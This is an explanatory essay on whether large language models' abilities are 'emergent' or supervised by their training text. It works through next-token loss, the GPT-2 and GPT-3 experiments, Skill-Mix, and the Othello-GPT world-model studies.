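# Emergence as behavior nobody trained for, and the objection that it was in the training data

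## Next-token prediction and the word "emergent"

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It is built from a neural network, a mathematical function with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Models built this way turned out to be able to translate between languages, add numbers and answer exam questions, although nobody had set them up specifically for these tasks. Many researchers call such abilities emergent. Others object that the documents were full of translations, sums and exam answers, and that the models learned the abilities from them. To judge between these views, one needs to know how the training works and which of several meanings of "emergent" is meant.

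### Predicting the next token

Text is split into tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Most common English words are one token, while a German compound like *Energieinhalt* takes three. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". In a toy version with only four possible tokens, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

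Training uses the same probabilities. In a training document the phrase really does continue in some particular way, so there is a true next token to compare with. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that true token. For a text with T predictions, the loss is the average:

loss = −(1/T) × [log p(first true token) + … + log p(last true token)]

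where each probability depends on all the text before that token.

Suppose the document continues "all the". With natural logarithms, the loss on "all" is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. The model next receives the true text, "So long and thanks for all", and gives "the" a probability of 0.77, for a loss of 0.26. The average over the two tokens is 0.54. If the document had continued with "that" instead of "all", the loss at that position would have been 2.53. A correct prediction made with probability 1 has a loss of zero. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts all the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

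Next-token prediction doesn't require anyone to label the documents, because the next word in the text is the right answer. As Jurafsky and Martin put it, "the natural sequence of words is its own supervision". The loss formula has no separate term for grammar, geography or arithmetic, and it counts the token after "The square root of 4 is" as much as the token after "thanks for". If some grasp of square roots makes that first token easier to predict, training favors weights that provide it, whether or not any developer had square roots in mind.

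### Labels, rewards and the stages of training

The older way to build a language system was supervised learning on labeled examples. To build a translator, developers collected sentences with their translations and trained a system to produce the translation from the original. Each task needed its own collection, typically of thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. In reinforcement learning, the system produces an answer, or a move in a game, and receives a score rather than the right answer. Training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

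Next-token training doesn't quite fit the usual labels of supervised and unsupervised learning. It resembles supervised learning because every position has a correct answer, but the answers come with the text, and nobody chose them to teach a task. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, described the model as beginning to learn translation, summarization and question answering "without any explicit supervision". Much of the later argument is about what counts as "explicit".

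Developers now train models in stages. The first and by far the longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in broad text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't follow instructions very well. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early failure in which a model was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and instead wrote an English sentence about the dog crossing the road. Post-training addresses this problem. In instruction tuning, developers continue next-token training on instructions paired with good responses, which is supervised learning in the traditional sense. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses, and training favors the better one. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

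Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. For a model in the Olmo 3 family, whose developers publish their training data, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, which is less than one percent of the total. Another 150 billion tokens fall in between, most of them in a phase developers call midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers a working definition of midtraining as a phase whose data is more specialized than in pretraining and often includes code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. In the 100-billion-token midtraining mix described in *Olmo 3* (2025), about 6 billion tokens come from collections of instructions with responses.

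Any claim that nobody trained a model for a task has to account for its pretraining data. GPT-3, the base model OpenAI described in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia. A base model from 2025 may well have been trained on material made to teach question answering before any post-training.

### Prompts, shots and benchmarks

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model to continue. If the prompt is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by "A:", the most likely next token is "Charles", and after that "Darwin". According to Jurafsky and Martin, prompting works because the training text contains so many questions followed by answers that answers are high-probability continuations of questions.

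The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), set the standard terms for testing models in this way. In a zero-shot test, the prompt holds only an instruction or a question. In a one-shot test it also holds one worked example, and in a few-shot test it holds several, typically 10 to 100, as many as GPT-3 could take in at once. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The three conditions used the same weights and differed only in the prompt.

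In-context learning is when a model does better at a task because of examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The improvement disappears when the examples are removed. Brown and colleagues intended the term to be neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from its training. Where the ability itself comes from is a separate dispute. "Zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no examples of the task; the training text may contain any number of them.

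Researchers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. MMLU, a common one, has 15,908 questions in 57 areas including medicine, law and computer science. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A score is only informative if the model did not train on the questions, which is often hard to guarantee because models train on text from the web and many benchmarks are posted there. The presence of test material in the training data is called contamination.

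### Four meanings of "emergent"

By 2024 the word "emergent" had become common in papers on language models, and its meaning had drifted. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, an examination of five popular claims about language models, found at least four distinct uses:

1. A property that a model has although nobody explicitly trained it for that. Their example is a 2021 report by Bommasani and colleagues, which described GPT-3's few-shot performance as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".
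2. A property that the model learned from its pretraining data. Rogers and Luccioni note that this is the opposite of the first use, and that "learned" would do just as well.
3. A property that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.
4. A property that appears with size both sharply and unpredictably.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergence by model size. It collects tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. Three-digit addition is the best-known case. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites figures showing that a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

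Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that jumps like this come from how researchers score models. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and assume as an approximation that the digits are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵, so as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, accuracy rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Steady improvement per digit looks like a jump when only perfect answers count. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the jump became a smooth curve. They also deliberately produced jumps in simple networks that reconstruct images by choosing a strict enough metric.

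That is a strong result about sharpness, but it leaves some questions about prediction open. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that an almost correct answer is often of little use, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. It adds that researchers devised the smoother scores only after seeing the jumps.

Whether anyone taught the model to add is a separate question. The dispute over training data concerns the first use of "emergent", for an ability that nobody explicitly trained for, and an ability can fit this use without fitting those that refer to size. In GPT-3, translation did so. Brown and colleagues tested models of eight sizes on translation between English and three other languages, in both directions, and found that performance rose smoothly with size throughout, so translation was not emergent in the sense of a sudden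 jump. Yet the training objective was, in their words, "not customized or designed for any task in particular", and translation is a standard example of an ability that nobody set out to train.

An ability can also count as emergent when models were trained for it. Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities includes eight-digit addition with a "scratchpad", for which researchers had trained models specifically to write out the intermediate steps. It qualified because the scratchpad only helped models above a certain size.

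In practice, writers mix these uses of the word. Wei and colleagues define emergence by model size, but they also call few-shot tasks unpredictable because the tasks "are not explicitly included in pre-training". That is a claim about data and needs its own evidence. A larger model can beat a smaller one because it has more capacity to absorb the same material. Rogers and Luccioni make this point about contamination, arguing that if both models trained on text similar to the test, we would expect the larger one to do better.

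"Emergent" also has an older scientific meaning. Krakauer and colleagues explain that, in the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when it allows a new and simpler description of a system that still predicts what the system will do. For example, an engineer can describe flowing water by its pressure and mass without following the molecules. Krakauer and colleagues think most talk of emergence in language models has little to do with this meaning, and that plainer words such as "learning" and "compression" would cover it. CSET uses a looser version of the older meaning, which no longer distinguishes one ability from another. It counts everything a neural network learns as emergent, because programmers specify the network's structure and training algorithm and then discover what the result can do.

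### What the two sides point to

Those who call abilities emergent in the first sense point out that the models learned them without labels and that they surprised developers. Nobody prepared translation lessons for GPT-3 or told it which parts of a document were answers, and developers generally find out what a model can do by testing it after training. If an ability surprises the people who built the model, it seems odd to say they trained the model to have it.

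Their critics point out that large web collections include lists of questions with answers, sentences next to their translations, and documents with summaries attached. Radford and colleagues themselves printed passages from GPT-2's training data in which a French phrase appears beside its English equivalent. Rogers and Luccioni add that ChatGPT could produce plausible-looking (though often illegal) chess moves, as one would expect given how many game transcripts are online. Some critics also suspect that the test questions themselves were in the training data.

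The two sides are partly addressing different questions, namely whether an ability surprised developers and whether the training data contained examples of it. A model could have learned translation from thousands of examples that its developers didn't know were in the data. Rogers and Luccioni therefore split the first use of "emergent" into two cases. In one, the model had no training data for the ability, and in the other, it had such data but the developers didn't know. They accept that the second case happens, but wrote in 2024 that they knew of no evidence for the first.

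## The case that capabilities appeared without being trained for

The best-known statement of this position is still in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a report by more than a hundred Stanford researchers. The report calls behavior emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Its main example is GPT-3's few-shot ability, or in-context learning, which it describes as neither trained for nor anticipated. It attributes this ability to GPT-3's size of 175 billion weights, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2.

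They date emergence to the machine learning of the 1990s, when programs started to work out from examples how to do a task. By that standard, a spam filter trained on labeled emails shows emergence too, so their definition alone doesn't conflict with the view that models learn their abilities from data. The stronger claim is that models have abilities nobody trained them for. Krakauer and colleagues list papers that call numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning emergent for this reason.

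### What "not trained for" includes

People who say a capability appeared without being trained for usually mean, among other things, that nobody labeled data for the task and that nobody designed the model or its objective for it. Both are true of GPT-3's pretraining, but we can learn little from them about what was in the training text.

Whether a capability was surprising depends on what the developers expected, and it is doubtful that in-context learning surprised GPT-3's developers. The GPT-2 team had already tried giving a model its task through the prompt, with weak results. Brown and colleagues reasoned that since language models improve smoothly with size, it was "plausible" that in-context learning would improve strongly too, and they trained GPT-3 to test that hypothesis. They expected the general ability, though they may not have foreseen each particular skill.

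The last premise is that the training data is unlikely to contain the test items or anything like them. The argument depends mostly on this premise, because if a model can do something that its training text never showed, copying can't be the explanation. It is also the one researchers can act on, by building tasks that are hard to find anywhere.

### Tasks built to be new

Brown and colleagues built several such tasks, including arithmetic problems and five kinds of word puzzle. Each kind distorts words in a different way, and GPT-3 receives a distorted word and an equals sign and has to produce the original. They used the 10,000 most common words of 5 to 14 letters and tested the model with no worked examples, with one, and with 100.

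| Puzzle | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters rotated | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Anagram, first and last letters fixed | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Anagram, first two and last two letters fixed | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Punctuation or spaces inserted | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
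| Letters reversed | stcejbo → objects | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Brown and colleagues infer from these scores that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time". It can rarely do them without examples, and the puzzles are so artificial that they are unlikely to be in the training text, though Brown and colleagues "cannot confirm this with certainty". The puzzles are also harder for a language model than they look, because GPT-3 receives tokens rather than letters and so needs some information about how its tokens are spelled. Solving an anagram also requires searching for a word that fits.

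Still, the inference is weaker than the table suggests. A score near zero without examples may only mean that the prompt didn't make the puzzle clear. Brown and colleagues say that zero-shot tests are sometimes "unfairly hard" for this reason. On the insertion puzzle, a single example raises GPT-3's score from 8% to 45%. One example is enough to show what someone wants, but it seems very little to learn a new skill from. The results on reversed words also weaken the inference. Reversal is as easy to state as any of the other rules, yet GPT-3 still got fewer than one word in 200 right after 100 examples. A general ability to pick up letter rules from examples ought to do better, unless tokens make reversal especially difficult.

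Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for the test's word pairs and found mostly palindromes such as "kayak = kayak", so GPT-3 had probably not memorized the answers. But the search covered only those pairs. Anagram games and text with stray punctuation are both common online, and a model could learn from them without having seen a test item such as "criroptuon".

The second test used invented words. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a definition, for instance that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, and asked for a sentence using the word. They wrote the first answer as an example, and GPT-3 wrote the next five in one session with no retries. All five were at least plausible. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote an odd sentence in which people did this to each other and then went out for ice cream, but it also made up a past tense, "screeghed".

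The people who built GPT-3 judged five sentences, so the test illustrates the ability more than it measures it. The words were certainly new, but dictionaries routinely define a word and then use it in a sentence. The test therefore shows that GPT-3 could apply a familiar activity to unfamiliar material. That is valuable, but it is a smaller claim than saying GPT-3 had an ability that its training text never showed.

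In their discussion of limitations, Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, describe a spectrum that runs from recognizing a task seen in training, through recognizing it in a different format, to learning a skill entirely from scratch. They think word scrambling and nonsense words are the most likely to be learned from scratch. They write that translation, one of the standard examples of an untrained ability, "clearly must be learned during pretraining", which means the model learned it from the text.

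### Too many combinations to have seen

Another argument relies on ordinary skills, which can combine in so many ways that no training set could contain every combination. A model that handles most combinations must therefore be handling some it has never seen. Arora and Goyal (2023) formalize this argument in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They argue against the view that everything a model does was already somewhere in its training text, often called the "stochastic parrot" view after a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues.

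They assume that language draws on a large stock of skills, and that understanding any passage takes a random combination of several. Their example is an old test sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand the causal link in "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations.

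They also take as given a scaling law, a formula fitted to experiments that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights N and number of training tokens D:

loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.61 is there because a text can usually continue in more than one way, so even a perfect model would sometimes guess wrong. The other two terms measure the model's shortcomings, and each shrinks by roughly half when N and D both grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's misunderstandings shrink along with these terms.

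The argument then goes as follows:

1. Take a model that misunderstands some small fraction of passages. Because skills mix at random, these failures can't all pile up on a large share of the skills, so the model must be competent at most single skills.
2. Join the passages together in twos. A joined passage contains a failure if either half does, so the failure rate roughly doubles.
3. Make the model and its data ten times larger. The failure rate halves, which brings it back to where it started.
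4. Apply step 1 again, treating each pair of skills as if it were one skill. The larger model is now as competent at most pairs as the smaller one was at single skills.

In one worked example, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at each of 10,000 skills individually. Each tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills it can combine, so a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be good at most sets of eight. There are more than 10^27 such sets, so the training text can have contained only a tiny fraction of them.

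The result is elegant but depends on its assumptions. Arora and Goyal don't explain why the scaling law holds, and their proof relies heavily on skills being mixed at random. The guarantee also covers only text of the same kind as the training text. The objection that the behavior was in the training data still applies to single skills, because the theory assumes that they come from related tasks the model "implicitly solved" while predicting words, and that the training text probably showed each of them.

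Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, turned the idea into a test in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They collected 101 skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. The test draws k skills and a topic at random. A chatbot must then write about the topic, using all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. When asked to use four skills in a text about dueling, GPT-4 wrote of a victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground", which covered both metaphor and everyday physics. The researchers tried some four-skill prompts themselves and needed more than seven minutes for each.

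GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of prompts with two skills, 52% with four, 36% with five and 29% with six. GPT-3.5 fell from 53% with two skills to 4% with five, and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 fell to 2% with just three. These scores count the best of three attempts. GPT-4 graded all the answers, including its own, but when five researchers graded a sample by hand, they differed from each other more than their average differed from GPT-4. In a stricter version, Yu and colleagues dropped the 17 most common skills and gave no credit when the text mentioned a skill by name. GPT-4 then scored 12% with five skills and 8% with six.

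The number of possible skill combinations can't show whether GPT-4 had seen these ones before unless we also know how rare the skills are. With 100 skills there are about 75 million sets of five, but a training set can contain far more sentences than that. Yu and colleagues estimate that RedPajama, an open collection of training text that they used for their calculations, has up to 50 billion sentences, which is several hundred for every set.

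They estimate that each of the less common skills appears on average in at most 1.44% of sentences, and each topic in at most 0.22%. If these occur independently, the expected number of appearances of a particular set of five skills together with a particular topic is at most

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

So at most about 7% of the combinations appear in the text. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, the remaining five percentage points, more than a third of its successes, must be on combinations it hadn't seen. With six skills the expected number drops to 0.001, and almost all successes would be on new combinations.

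That is a clever way to test for novelty when OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, but the result depends heavily on including the topic. Without it, the same formula gives about 31 appearances of each set of five skills. Even with six skills it gives 0.45, well above GPT-4's 8%. The calculation can therefore show only that GPT-4 combined skills on a topic where they hadn't appeared together, not that they had never appeared together at all. The independence assumption is also weak. Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs, and rhetorical devices probably cluster in speeches and advertisements, which would raise the true count. The stricter scores also rest on fewer than 100 prompts, so "12%" means fewer than 12 successful texts.

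The conclusion may well be right anyway. If so, it refutes the claim that a model can only repeat what it has read, but it is much less clear that it shows an untrained ability. Someone who has learned multiplication can multiply two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied before, and we would still say that she was taught to multiply. In Arora and Goyal's own account, nearly every passage in the training text combines several skills, so the model gets constant practice at combining them, though not in every particular combination. A critic can therefore accept everything in Skill-Mix and still say that the data taught models both the skills and how to mix them.

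### A board that was never in the data

A third kind of evidence comes from inside a model. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the current color of the discs on the board.

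The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square that players can choose, and the data didn't indicate that C4 lies below B4, or that there was a board at all. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate rose to 0.02%.

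They then looked for the board with probes, which are small, separate classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity. The best probe got the state of a square (empty, black or white) wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues also changed the internal activity so that the probe classified one disc as the other color, and this let them steer the network's predictions. This suggests that Othello-GPT uses the board information to predict moves.

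The result has held up fairly well. The first probes had to be nonlinear, which raised the worry that a powerful probe, rather than the network, was working out the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) answers much of this worry by showing that a linear probe works well on the same network if it sorts discs by whether they belong to the player about to move or the opponent, rather than by color. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy. Much of an Othello position follows from who played where, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline that never flips a disc. It concludes that the evidence for a world model (an internal representation of the situation that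 the data describes) is strongest for the "mine or theirs" version of the board.

This is the best of the three kinds of evidence that abilities can appear without being trained for, because researchers know exactly what was in the training data, and it contained no boards. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work to support his view that "LLMs build world models", and he connected this to a qualified claim that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), a philosophical assessment of such claims, accepts that Othello-GPT has and uses a representation of the board, but objects that calling that representation a world model doesn't by itself justify attributing broader capacities.

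The 20 million games did demonstrate legal moves, though they never showed the board. Keeping track of the board makes legal moves predictable, so training pushed the network toward tracking it even though nobody programmed it to. Training can push a language model toward some grasp of square roots in the same way.

### Does the model have the whole board?

If training only pushes a network toward whatever helps with the next move, we might expect it to learn only a partial or patchy representation of the board. Several later papers have found something like this.

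Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain why a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall, where play continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full. The paper proposes two stricter tests. If two different sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, the model should be able to tell them apart.

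Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to Li and colleagues' networks. The one trained on random games did well. Another, trained on a set of about 140,000 championship games minus some held out for testing, did badly, and it failed immediately when Vafa and colleagues replaced its top-ranked moves with others. The two networks had looked similar on the older tests.

The same team trained models on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal, and a probe could recover the current intersection more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by one model's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. A model trained on shortest routes produced valid directions 99% of the time, but that fell to 69% when random detours replaced about 1% of its turns. A model trained on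 random walks handled detours far better, although it still often failed to treat two routes to the same place as equivalent.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model uses the board when it learns something new. They gave Othello positions arbitrary labels, trained the models a little further on a few labeled games, and looked at how they labeled the rest. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. On this measure a transformer, the kind of network used in GPT models, scored 0.70 out of 1 after training on Othello and 0.71 without it. Othello training did help the other kinds of network they tried. When they trained a model to write out the board, it often made errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged, which they described as recovering "enough of" the board to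 find a legal move.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports a similar result for chess models. In ordinary games, even the models trained on the smaller datasets made legal moves at least about 95% of the time. But the paper also tested the models against adversaries that chose moves to lead them into an error, and for most of the models, at least one adversary succeeded in nearly every game.

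These findings don't overturn the original one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes Othello-GPT as having both a world model, which explains part of its behavior, and brittle rules of thumb, which explain some of the rest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two senses of "world model". In the weak sense, a probe can read the state of the world from the network. In the strong sense, the model is also coherent, used by the network, and good for new situations. The paper finds mostly the weak sense in language models, and gives the Othello network trained on random games as an example of the strong one. It explains the difference by arguing that how much of the world's structure a model learns depends on how much of it the training data require.

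That explanation fits the difference between the two Othello networks. Random games lead to many odd positions, so a network needs something close to the full rules to predict them, and it also had far more of these games to learn from. Expert games cover a much narrower range of positions, where shortcuts work well. The board emerged without anyone putting it in the data, but how much of it emerged depended heavily on which games the researchers chose.

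## The case that ordinary text supervised every capability

People who doubt that language models have untrained abilities think that web text shapes a model much as the choice of games shaped the Othello networks. They argue that a model can't predict text full of translations and summaries well without learning to produce them. The GPT-2 paper contains an early and influential version of this view. Their opponents cite the same paper because it describes GPT-2 as learning without explicit supervision.

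### Writing the task into the text

By 2019 researchers could train one system on several tasks at once, but the two most ambitious attempts that Radford and colleagues knew of used only 10 and 17 pairs of a dataset and a training objective. They thought this was far too few, because learning systems typically needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalize well, and each pair counts as only one example for a system meant to generalize across tasks. Building that many datasets by hand would be very hard.

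Radford and colleagues described the problem in terms of probabilities. A system for one task estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same English sentence might need to be translated into French, summarized or judged for its tone. Some earlier systems gave each task its own component in the network, but Radford and colleagues preferred the simpler idea of stating the task in words.

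They took this idea from *The Natural Language Decathlon* (decaNLP), by McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), who rewrote every item in ten existing datasets as a question, a context and an answer. For a translation item, the context is an English sentence and the question asks for its translation into German. They then trained a single network on all ten tasks, with no component reserved for any of them. The network learned to identify the task from the wording, though its best scores add up to 572 out of a possible 1,000, compared with 586 for ten copies that each trained on one task. Joint training cut the translation score from 25.5 to 13.7 but more than doubled the score on another task.

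People had still marked the answers in all ten datasets. Radford and colleagues pointed out that a translation example can be written as one sequence, with "translate to french" followed by the English text and then the French text. Such a sequence is just a document, and the web already contains others that do roughly the same thing. Their paper prints six passages from WebText, GPT-2's training data, that contain both French and English. In one, a man says "like they say in French: Je ne suis pas un imbecile", and the writer adds "[I'm not a fool]". A news story quotes a Canadian politician's post in French, then gives an English version after the words "which translates as". Another passage gives the French wording of a patent notice, "translated to English".

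Such a passage is a natural demonstration, meaning ordinary text in which someone happens to perform a task. The training signal it provides is called implicit supervision. A model can predict the English half of the news story's sentence well only by working out what the French means, even though nobody labeled that half as an answer. The words "which translates as" specify the task, as the question does in decaNLP.

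GPT-2's training data contained demonstrations of tasks by design. Radford and colleagues collected about 8 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had earned at least 3 "karma", the site's measure of approval. They write that they wanted the dataset to be large and diverse "in order to collect natural language demonstrations of tasks", and they deliberately didn't choose which tasks. So it is fair to say that nobody set out to train GPT-2 to translate in particular, but its developers hoped it would learn tasks from examples in the text.

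Internet users often write "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) before a short summary. In one experiment, Radford and colleagues used this as a task description by putting "TL;DR:" after news articles. GPT-2 then produced something like a summary, scoring 21.4 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 15.0 without the cue. The summaries were poor, since three random sentences from the article scored 21.0. But the improvement from adding the cue is hard to explain unless GPT-2 had learned from its training text what tends to follow "TL;DR".

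### Two losses on one document

The paper's central argument is that a model that is perfect at predicting all the text must also be perfect at the tasks in it. A small example shows why. Take the nine-word document "translate to French the cat sleeps le chat dort", and count each word as one token. Suppose a model gives the true tokens these probabilities:

| Part of the document | Probability of each true token | Sum of losses |
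|---|---|---|
| Task | translate 0.001, to 0.5, French 0.1 | 9.90 |
| Input | the 0.1, cat 0.01, sleeps 0.02 | 10.82 |
| Output | le 0.5, chat 0.4, dort 0.25 | 3.00 |

Supervised training, as in decaNLP, counts only the output tokens. Its loss is 3.00/3, or 1.00. Next-token training counts all nine tokens, so its loss is 23.72/9, or 2.64. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The two losses use the same formula, and the terms for "le", "chat" and "dort" appear in both. Next-token training simply adds six more terms.
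2. At any one position, the average loss over many documents is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation really occurs. Suppose writers translate "cat" as "chat" 90% of the time and as "minou" (kitty) 10% of the time. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33. One that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 0.47.
3. A flexible enough model can match the true frequencies at every position at once. It then has the lowest possible loss on every term, and therefore the lowest possible total.
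4. Since it has the lowest possible loss on every term, it has the lowest possible loss on the output terms. That is the minimum of the supervised loss.

Perfect translation doesn't guarantee a low next-token loss, because a model could still be very bad at predicting which English sentence someone will ask about. If our model assigned probability 1 to the three French words and nothing else changed, its next-token loss would only fall from 2.64 to 2.30.

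The first step also matters for models that are far from perfect. Gradient descent reduces a sum of terms, and its adjustment to the weights is the sum of the adjustments for each term. Every time training reaches this document, it therefore makes the same correction for the French words that supervised translation training would make, mixed with corrections for the other six. So I think "unsupervised" is a misleading description of training on such a document, even though nobody labeled it.

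### Limits of the argument

Real models don't reach the minimum next-token loss. Radford and colleagues report that all four of their models still underfit WebText, meaning they had not learned all they could from it. When two models are both short of the minimum, the one with the lower loss can still be worse at a task.

Suppose that one token in 100,000 belongs to the output of a translation. Model A can't translate. Its loss is 5 on those tokens and 3.000 on all the others, for an average of 3.00002. Model B translates well, with a loss of 1 on those tokens, but it is slightly worse on everything else, at 3.001, for an average of 3.00098. B's skill at translation lowers its average by only 0.00004, so next-token training favors A, even though B is much better at translation.

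A model with too few weights or too little training may therefore improve on common tokens first and learn rare tasks late or never. This fits Radford and colleagues' finding that models beat trivial methods at question answering and translation only once they were large enough. It may also explain why a larger model can learn more from the same data, since a small one still has more to gain from common tokens than from rare tasks.

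In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models could learn several tasks from whole documents in the decaNLP format, but learning was "much slower than in explicitly supervised approaches". Web text is far messier, and they describe the move from that setup to ordinary language as a large step.

A more basic limit is that the loss only measures predictions in contexts that occur in the data. Two models that agree in all those contexts have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. If no document contains a request to translate a chess game into rhyming French, the loss is the same whether a model would answer with verse or with gibberish. The model's answer depends on how it generalizes, which the argument doesn't explain. This gap is serious because some of the evidence for untrained abilities comes from prompts designed to be unlike any document,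 such as the scrambled words used to test GPT-3.

Even in familiar contexts, perfect prediction means imitating what people write, including their mistakes. One of the six passages from WebText gives "As-tu aller au cinéma?" as French for "Did you go to the movies?". The correct French is "Es-tu allé au cinéma?", but a perfect predictor of web text would sometimes make the same mistake.

### What good prediction requires

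Ilya Sutskever, a coauthor of the GPT-2 paper and later OpenAI's chief scientist, has made a broader argument that doesn't depend on natural demonstrations. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He argued that people's thoughts, feelings and circumstances shape what they write, so a model that keeps getting better at predicting their words has to learn about those causes too.

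Ilya Sutskever gave his best-known example in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, the day after GPT-4's release. Alan Thompson published a transcript as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). In the example, a model is given the text of a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and begins to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the next word. Sutskever argued that predicting that word better requires a better understanding of the story.

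He also described early evidence from OpenAI, where researchers had trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether the review was positive or negative. Nobody had labeled the reviews for this purpose. But angry and happy customers write different words, so tracking which one is writing helps predict the next character.

This is a good argument that next-token training can reward understanding, but the reward may be very small. Suppose the novel has ten suspects. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 2.30 on the culprit's name, and one that is 90% sure of the right name has a loss of 0.11. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the difference is about 0.00002 per token. The argument is more convincing when applied to the whole book, because keeping track of who knows what and who is lying helps predict dialogue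 throughout, and in many other books as well.

The model might also get the name right more easily, by having read a review that gives away the ending or learned that the culprit in such novels is often the least likely suspect. The training loss is the same however the model arrives at the right name. Vafa and colleagues found that a network can predict legal Othello moves and taxi turns almost perfectly even when its representation of the board or the city is patchy.

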